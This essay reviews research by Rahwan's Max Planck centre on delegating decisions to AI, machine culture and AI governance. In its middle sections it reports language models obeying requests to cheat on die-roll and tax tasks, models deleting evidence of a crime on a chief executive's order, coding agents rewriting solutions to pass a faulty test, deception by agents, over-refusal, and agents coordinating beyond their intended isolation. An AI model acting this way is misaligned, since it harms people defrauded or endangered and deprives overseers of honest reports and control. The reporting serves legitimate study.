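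The drop from 95% to 15% in the table compares acting oneself with using a machine, not human agents with machine agents, since neither of the first two experiments had human agents. To compare the two kinds of agent, the researchers asked 390 principals to write instructions for both. They found no evidence that principals asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to in the die-roll task. In a later experiment on taxes, principals wanted machine agents to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents 85.0%, a small difference that outside raters could not detect in the wording of the instructions. In a supplementary study where agents had a track record, however, principals preferred to hire agents who had lied before, and they were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

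*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation made people less selfish in a game in which a group must pay jointly to avert a loss. But it also cites work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about equally generous whether someone had handed a decision to a language model or the model had taken over by chance.

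### Obedient agents

The difference between people and machines was much larger in how they carried out instructions as agents. In the die-roll task, 975 people received the principals' written instructions and could earn a bonus for following them. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, received the same instructions. Both nearly always obeyed requests for honesty. When the principal asked for maximum cheating, human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 93%. The result held when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so it did not depend on how principals address machines.

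The tax experiment used a more realistic kind of cheating. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. When told to declare nothing, human agents did so 26% of the time and GPT-4 did so 61% of the time. In the full breakdown, given in the working-paper version by Köbis and colleagues, both declared everything in 35% of cases, so people were no more likely than GPT-4 to refuse outright. Most human agents cheated, but they hid part of the income (39%) more often than all of it, while GPT-4 rarely hid only part (4%).

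The researchers then tried three more models: GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.3. In the die-roll task, Llama complied with 79% of the fully dishonest requests and the other models, including GPT-4, with 98%. To reduce compliance, the researchers added guardrails, which were short messages against dishonesty. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, one was a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and one was the instruction "you are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". Each message appeared either in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, or at the end of the principal's request.

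The explicit ban at the end of the request worked best for every model. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations, but the three newer models still cheated in most cases with the other five. In the tax task, milder messages at the end of the request also worked, except with Llama. These results are discouraging for developers because a general reminder in the system prompt would cover many tasks, whereas a specific ban requires someone to foresee each form of cheating.

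Even a perfect guardrail might have side effects. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) analyse a mathematical model in which people choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that can also cheat. People who like to cooperate with other cooperators choose the restricted AI because it makes their promises credible. Selfish people keep the unrestricted AI, exploit the cooperators and earn more. If people with higher earnings become more common over time, cooperators dwindle until nobody wants the restricted AI. The outcome can be better if people are able to refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted.

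### Newer models

The four models in the delegation study date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. *I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, January 2026) tested 16 models on a more serious request. Each model monitored staff messages at a fictional bank, with orders to protect profits and obey the chief executive. An employee who had discovered fraud wrote that he was bleeding in the basement, and the chief executive told the model to delete all his messages.

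In ten runs each, GPT-5.2 tried to get help every time, Gemini 3 Pro deleted the messages nine times, and GPT-4.1, Grok 3 and Mistral Large deleted them every time. Four of the 16 models never complied, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had obeyed nearly every request to misreport die rolls. A model that refuses to hide a violent crime may still help with petty fraud, so these results can't replace a new run of the original tasks.

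Some newer models also refuse when they arguably should help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested whether models would help users get round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. When the rule came from an illegitimate authority, GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode helped 17% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 helped 54% of the time and Grok-4 helped 70% of the time.

Other recent tests concern cheating that no user asked for. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), coding agents faced a faulty test that they were not allowed to edit. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 120 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its solution to satisfy the faulty test in 103 of 120. Yet both models had rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas in another part of the study. *AgentDecept* (2026), which tested agents under pressure, found the most deception in Gemini 3.1 Pro, little in GPT-6 Astra and none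 in the clear-cut runs of Claude Opus 5.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning before answering made several families of models more honest, while people tend to become less honest when they have time to deliberate. But none of these studies repeated the die-roll or tax task, so they don't show how often current models would follow the instructions that Köbis and colleagues collected.

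### From cents to fraud

A participant who lied on every roll gained 25 cents. Köbis and colleagues reply that the die-roll task predicts real misconduct, including fare-dodging, misbehaviour at school and deceptive selling, and that laboratory tax experiments match real tax compliance fairly well. But in those comparisons, people reported and acted for themselves. They are weaker evidence that someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" would let software falsify a tax return. In that case there is far more to gain, a fine is possible and the instruction itself may become evidence.

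The study also mentions real cases, such as a ride-hailing algorithm that urged drivers to relocate to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. These cases show that a broad profit goal can cause harm, but they do not show whether anyone chose the goal to avoid asking for the harm directly. The experiments are most convincing on the narrower point that the design of an interface affects how much cheating people request.

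### Strategies that outlast the machine

People can pass on what they learn from a machine. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) define the term as culture that machines generate or pass on. Culture evolves because people come up with different ideas and practices (variation), learn them from one another (transmission) and keep some rather than others (selection). Brinkmann and colleagues argue that machines now affect all three. A game-playing program can invent a strategy, a chatbot can teach it, and a recommendation algorithm can influence which strategies people see.

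The clearest example of people learning from AI is the board game Go, where human players improved after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that experts found alien. To study this process under controlled conditions, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues designed a puzzle with a strategy that people rarely find. They described the study in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), which *Nature Communications* published in 2026.

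Players made ten moves through a network of linked positions, and each link gained or lost them points. The best strategy was to accept losses early on to reach links worth 400 points each. People tend to miss this strategy because they avoid immediate losses. The 1,155 participants formed 30 groups, each with five "generations" of eight players. All the players were human in 15 of the groups, while in the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines that had learned the game on their own.

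From the second generation on, players saw the scores of five members of the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them, and later recorded their own moves for the next generation. Every network was new, so copying a particular route did not help.

In the all-human groups, one of 600 people found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed groups, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. In nine of these 15 groups, people still used the strategy in the last generation, three generations after anyone had watched a machine play. Roughly 30% to 50% of the human players in each generation of the mixed groups also described the strategy in writing, so they understood it and were not only imitating.

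The strategy persisted among the best players in each generation, but not all players used it. The mixed groups' lead over the all-human groups shrank from about 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the last. The machines also trained on 1,000 networks in the five minutes people took to practise on six. The experiment shows that people rarely find the strategy in a few minutes, but they might do better with weeks to practise.

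Brinkmann and colleagues propose three conditions for a machine's discovery to last in human culture. First, people must be unlikely to make the discovery without the machine, or the machine adds nothing. Second, they must be able to learn and teach it. Third, its advantage must be visible, so that people know whom to copy. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, does not yet meet the second condition, because scientists use its predictions but have not learned to make them themselves.

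The puzzle met all three conditions, so the experiment can't show that each is necessary. A computer simulation provides partial evidence that each is. When simulated learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer, adding machines made no lasting difference. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) presents the conditions as strict requirements, but the published abstract, which The Living Library reposted, calls them "dimensions" that modulate a machine's influence.

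### ChatGPT's words in human speech

People can also pick up habits from machines that bring them no advantage. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) searched everyday talk for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. The Center conducted the study with the Center for Adaptive Rationality and others. Written texts are poor evidence because the author may have pasted in the chatbot's sentences. The researchers first studied academic talks on YouTube, but speakers often script those too. In a later revision, they used 824,634 podcast episodes screened for unscripted conversation.

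To identify the words ChatGPT overuses, the researchers had OpenAI's models edit human texts and counted which words became more common. "Delve" came at or near the top. They then estimated how often podcasters would have said each word if ChatGPT had never existed. To do this, they took words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do and combined their frequencies into a weighted average that had closely matched the overused word's frequency before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any gap between the two after the release is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.

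In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than expected 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The rise was about 31% in business podcasts, and there was no rise in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the evidence was strong for only 13.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot can cause such changes. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23%, and only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The effect is about as large as in studies of conversations between people, but a chatbot talks to millions of people at once,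 in much the same words.

The experiment covers a single session, and the podcasts include only English speakers who choose to talk in public. The podcast data can't show whether a speaker picked up a word from ChatGPT, from AI-written text or from other people. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell to 15% below its expected level in science and technology podcasts and 30% below in business ones, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common than expected. Speakers may have started to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing, but OpenAI's newer models also use it less than people do, and the data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

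## What has the Center contributed to the governance of AI?

In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), written while he was still at MIT, Rahwan proposed that the public should help set the goals of AI systems that affect everyone. The Center has since run experiments and surveys on what people will accept from such systems, and Rahwan has added his own recommendations. The effect of this work on policy is much harder to trace than its findings.

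### Society in the loop

Oversight of a machine usually relies on a "human in the loop", an operator who watches the system, corrects its mistakes and answers for the result. This works when a pilot takes over from an autopilot, because everyone on the plane agrees on what a mistake is. But people disagree about what counts as a mistake in a program that ranks news for millions of readers, and a ranking that suits some may harm others. An operator has no authority to settle such disagreements.

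Rahwan proposes keeping the operator and adding a social contract. Philosophers such as Hobbes, Locke and Rousseau used this idea to explain why people should obey a government. They argued that people accept a government's power on certain terms, and in most versions people can hold the government to those terms. Rahwan argues that algorithms now have some power of this kind, so the public should set the terms for algorithms too.

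Society would have to decide how to trade one value against another, and who benefits and who is made worse off. A review of the field, *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), gives the example of a feature that makes a driverless car safer for pedestrians but less safe for passengers. Those affected could vote or negotiate on whether to allow it. Engineers would then build the agreed terms into the system, and auditors would check that it kept to them. Rahwan wants institutions that let people "program, debug, and monitor the algorithmic social contract".

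The first difficulty is translating what citizens say about fairness or privacy into the quantity engineers need, one that a program can calculate. But a vote can fail even when everyone's preferences are clear. Suppose a city must choose between three camera systems, one that protects privacy best, one that catches the most criminals and one that costs least. Three equally large groups of residents rank them as follows.

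| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Privacy | Security | Low cost |
| B | Security | Low cost | Privacy |
| C | Low cost | Privacy | Security |

Suppose two thirds of a city's residents prefer a private system to a secure one, two thirds prefer the secure one to a cheap one, and two thirds prefer the cheap one to the private one. Whichever system the city picks, a majority will prefer a particular alternative. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose book Rahwan cites, proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. Negotiation avoids this problem, but groups with little bargaining power tend to get little out of it.

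Citizens also have limited time. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), a book Rahwan acknowledges as an influence, the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that ordinary people cannot follow public affairs closely enough to direct them. Under an algorithmic social contract, they might also have to follow thousands of technical trade-offs.

According to Fondazione CRT, the Italian foundation behind a prize that Rahwan received, the goal is a process by which different communities decide which values their machines should reflect, so the public doesn't have to agree on a single contract for the whole world. This approach is consistent with the differences between countries in the Moral Machine data, though it is easier to arrange for a city's cameras than for a chatbot that people use everywhere.

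### Bots that pass as people

A society might have to decide whether machines must always identify themselves. The question became practical in 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, a voice assistant that could pass for a person on the telephone. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tested whether cooperation between people and machines becomes less efficient when the machines disclose what they are.

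The participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the cooperator earns none. A player always earns more in a single round by defecting, but cooperating can earn more over many rounds because each player can punish the other for defecting.

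The bots used a learning algorithm from *Cooperating with machines* (2018), an earlier paper by Jacob Crandall, Rahwan and others. The algorithm has several strategies, some of which offer the partner a fair deal and punish the partner for breaking it. It switches strategy when the current one earns less than a target based on earlier rounds.

Nearly 700 people took part, some with a human partner and some with a bot. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and others the opposite, to separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from the effect of the label. Participants cooperated more with bots that passed as human than with real humans. This advantage disappeared when participants knew they were playing with a bot, and their prejudice against bots did not fade over the rounds even though the bots cooperated.

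The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* applies the result to help desks, which might solve problems faster if their bots could pretend to be people. The researchers did not recommend this. They said society would have to decide where transparency matters more than efficiency. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at Oxford, told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped for a right to know in most situations, and at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm.

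Lawmakers have mostly chosen transparency. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from August 2026, requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. It makes exceptions where this is obvious and for some authorised uses against crime, but not for bots that work better when people think they are human. A narrower Californian law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

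The experiment is a poor argument for relaxing these rules. The bots' advantage depended on a false label, and people will believe such labels only as long as most of the partners they meet online really are human. If disguised bots became common, people might start to suspect everyone and cooperate less with human partners too. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and people who now work with chatbots every day may be less prejudiced against them, in which case disclosure would reduce cooperation less than it did in 2019.

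### Faster decisions, more mistakes

Several governments use AI to process welfare claims. This can shorten the wait for a decision, but the systems have also denied claims unfairly and flagged innocent people for fraud. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over the false accusation of thousands of parents who received childcare benefits, in a scandal where the tax authority had used a risk-scoring algorithm.

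In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for speed. Participants compared slower human officials with an AI system that decided sooner but wrongly rejected more claims. The increase in error ranged from 5% to 30%. The American sample was representative of the population, while the main British sample had roughly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants. Participants also judged the choice from the other group's point of view.

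The public as a whole tolerated a modest loss of accuracy for a faster decision. Claimants were less willing to accept AI, and Dong (2024) reported in an early version of the study that their aversion was stronger regardless of the balance between speed and accuracy. Making the system more accurate might therefore not persuade them to accept it.

This matters for anyone who sets policy by survey. As a hypothetical example, suppose that one person in five claims benefits, and that 30% of claimants and 60% of everyone else would accept the faster system. A representative poll would find 54% in favour (0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60), although most of the people whose claims the system would decide are against it.

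Officials can't solve this by trying to imagine what claimants want. Non-claimants misjudged the views of claimants, though claimants predicted the views of non-claimants fairly well. According to idw, a German science news service, the misjudgements persisted when the researchers offered some British participants a bonus for accurate estimates, so the error doesn't seem to come from a lack of effort.

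The researchers also told some participants that they could appeal to a human administrator. This raised trust slightly and barely changed their views on using AI for the task. An appeal to a person is the usual legal remedy for automated decisions, and European data protection law guarantees one in many cases. But the appeal in the study was hypothetical, and claimants who had won one might feel differently.

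Dong and colleagues recommend that governments not calibrate welfare systems to the average opinion, and these results support that recommendation well. The survey can't settle how much weight claimants' views should carry against those of the taxpayers who fund the system, because that is a question of values. But claimants are harmed by both the delays and the wrongful rejections, and Rahwan's social contract is supposed to take account of who is harmed.

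### What people fear in 20 countries

The Center has also asked why people object to AI in some jobs more than in others. For *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,000 people, a representative sample of 500 in each country, about AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists.

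Participants rated how much each job requires certain psychological traits, such as warmth, fairness and competence, and how far AI could have those traits. They also said how much they would fear AI in the job. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that fear would depend on the gap between the two ratings. Someone who thinks that a judge must be fair and that AI can't be fair should fear an AI judge, even if they expect it to be very competent. The model also predicted differences between countries, because cultures differ in what they expect of a doctor or a priest and in what they think AI can do.

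*Fears about artificial intelligence*, a summary on HealthManagement.org, reports that fear was higher in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, especially of AI judges and doctors, and lower in Japan, China and Turkey. People feared AI journalists least. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* suggests this is because readers can decide what to do with a news story, while a defendant has little choice about a verdict. In some countries people strongly feared AI doctors and care workers, which they thought would lack empathy. An earlier study by Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan found first signs of a similar reaction to AI managers, which people disliked more than AI co-workers or tools.

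Dong and colleagues hope the model will help developers design AI and communicate about it in ways that suit each culture. They distinguish legitimate fears, which developers should address, from psychological barriers that keep people from using something beneficial. The survey can't show which fears are legitimate because it measured people's beliefs about AI's abilities, not the abilities themselves. A company could close the gap by building an AI doctor that listens better, or by running advertisements that persuade patients it already does. The model predicts less fear in both cases, but the advertisements wouldn't improve patients' care. The same people also rated both AI's traits and their own fear, so a general dislike of AI could have affected both answers.

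### What Rahwan recommends

Rahwan's advice on policy goes further than any of these studies. In The National's *AI can change the world, but humans must remain 'in charge'* (2025), he compared AI regulation to seat belts and speed limits. The history of seat belts makes the comparison less reassuring, because American law did not begin to require them in new cars until 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T.

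By September 2026, when BIFOLD interviewed him, Rahwan was asking for evidence much earlier, before a class of autonomous systems goes into wide use. He said experiments, field trials and sandboxes (restricted settings for trying out a technology) should show how the systems affect people's behaviour. He also wanted designs that make it hard to obtain an outcome without taking responsibility for how it is achieved, a recommendation that follows from the finding that people cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal. Because forecasts will often be wrong, he preferred deployments that can be undone.

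Meeting the evidence standard takes time, and if driverless cars or medical systems would save lives, each additional year of trials means more deaths. Research is also slow compared with AI, as the outdated models in the delegation study show. If every new model needed its own behavioural study, the studies would be rushed or the models would be obsolete before anyone could use them. Rahwan's word "class" may ease this problem by allowing one study to inform rules for many products. How people behave when they can set a dial to "maximize profit", for example, probably depends more on the dial than on the model behind it. How readily the machines obey, however, varies between models and needs fresh tests. Rahwan did not specify how much evidence would be enough, or who should judge it.

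Reversibility is meant to cover the cases the evidence misses. A company can withdraw a model in a day, but the habits people have formed by then may outlast it, as the machines' strategy outlasted the machines in the Center's puzzle experiment. A deployment is therefore reversible mainly at the beginning, while few people use it and someone is checking how it affects them, so small field trials are more valuable than a promise to switch the system off later.

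Rahwan's other concern was that developers test agents one at a time and then deploy them in crowds, where they negotiate with one another, imitate one another and may all settle on the same strategy. He wants tests on populations of agents and on markets, along with logs that auditors can read and clear rules on liability. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave this concern some support by reporting that agents meant to work in isolation had communicated and acted together. Such tests are difficult to organise because a crowd's behaviour depends on who is in it. A developer can run a thousand copies of its own agent, but in a real market they will meet other companies' agents, so regulators or the companies jointly would have to run some of the tests.

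*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), which Rahwan co-wrote with Alfonseca, Cebrian and others, argued that even a very good test has a theoretical limit, because no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether it is harmless. Researchers at Cambridge replied in CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that this does not rule out practical safety work, because it may still be possible to check particular designs.

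### The AI100 report

Rahwan also helped write the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project run from Stanford University. Every five years, a panel of experts answers the same questions about the state of AI and its effects on society. The 2026 report came out on 10 November. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired its 12-person panel, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*.

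Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the main conclusions of a panel that included Rahwan. The panel found that AI is changing billions of lives while the public has had little say in how companies develop and deploy it. It thus found little of the society-in-the-loop that Rahwan had proposed nine years earlier. The panel also described AI governance as fragmented and increasingly a matter of national security, with little agreement between states.

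In an interview published by hpd on 18 November, *„KI ist zu einer prägenden Kraft unserer Welt geworden“*, Rahwan said that the 2021 panel had been very positive about AI's potential but had failed to foresee the arrival of ChatGPT. He attributed this partly to scaling, because larger models and more data had produced new abilities without the conceptual breakthroughs that progress normally depends on. The 2026 panel does not expect its forecasts to be any better, and warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

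Another of its conclusions is that a small number of American and Chinese organisations develop the most advanced AI, which raises the question of who will own it and have access to it. This complicates a social contract, because the European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its market, but European voters have no say over what laboratories in California or Hangzhou decide to build. In the interview, Rahwan discussed this growing concentration of power and argued that Europe must use its "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending far more on science after 1957. He remained optimistic that AI would speed up scientific discovery. But if Europe races to catch up, it will be tempted to skip the slow behavioural experiments that he had called for two months earlier.

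### Effects on policy

Driverless cars are still the clearest case of this research reaching policymakers, since Bonnefon chaired the European Commission's expert group on them. The disclosure experiment is harder to connect to any law. California passed its bot law in 2018, and a different expert group advising the Commission wrote in April 2019 that people have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Ishowo-Oloko and her co-authors published their results that November, after the principle behind Article 50 had been set out. The welfare study and the survey of fears are more recent and have so far produced only advice for governments and developers.
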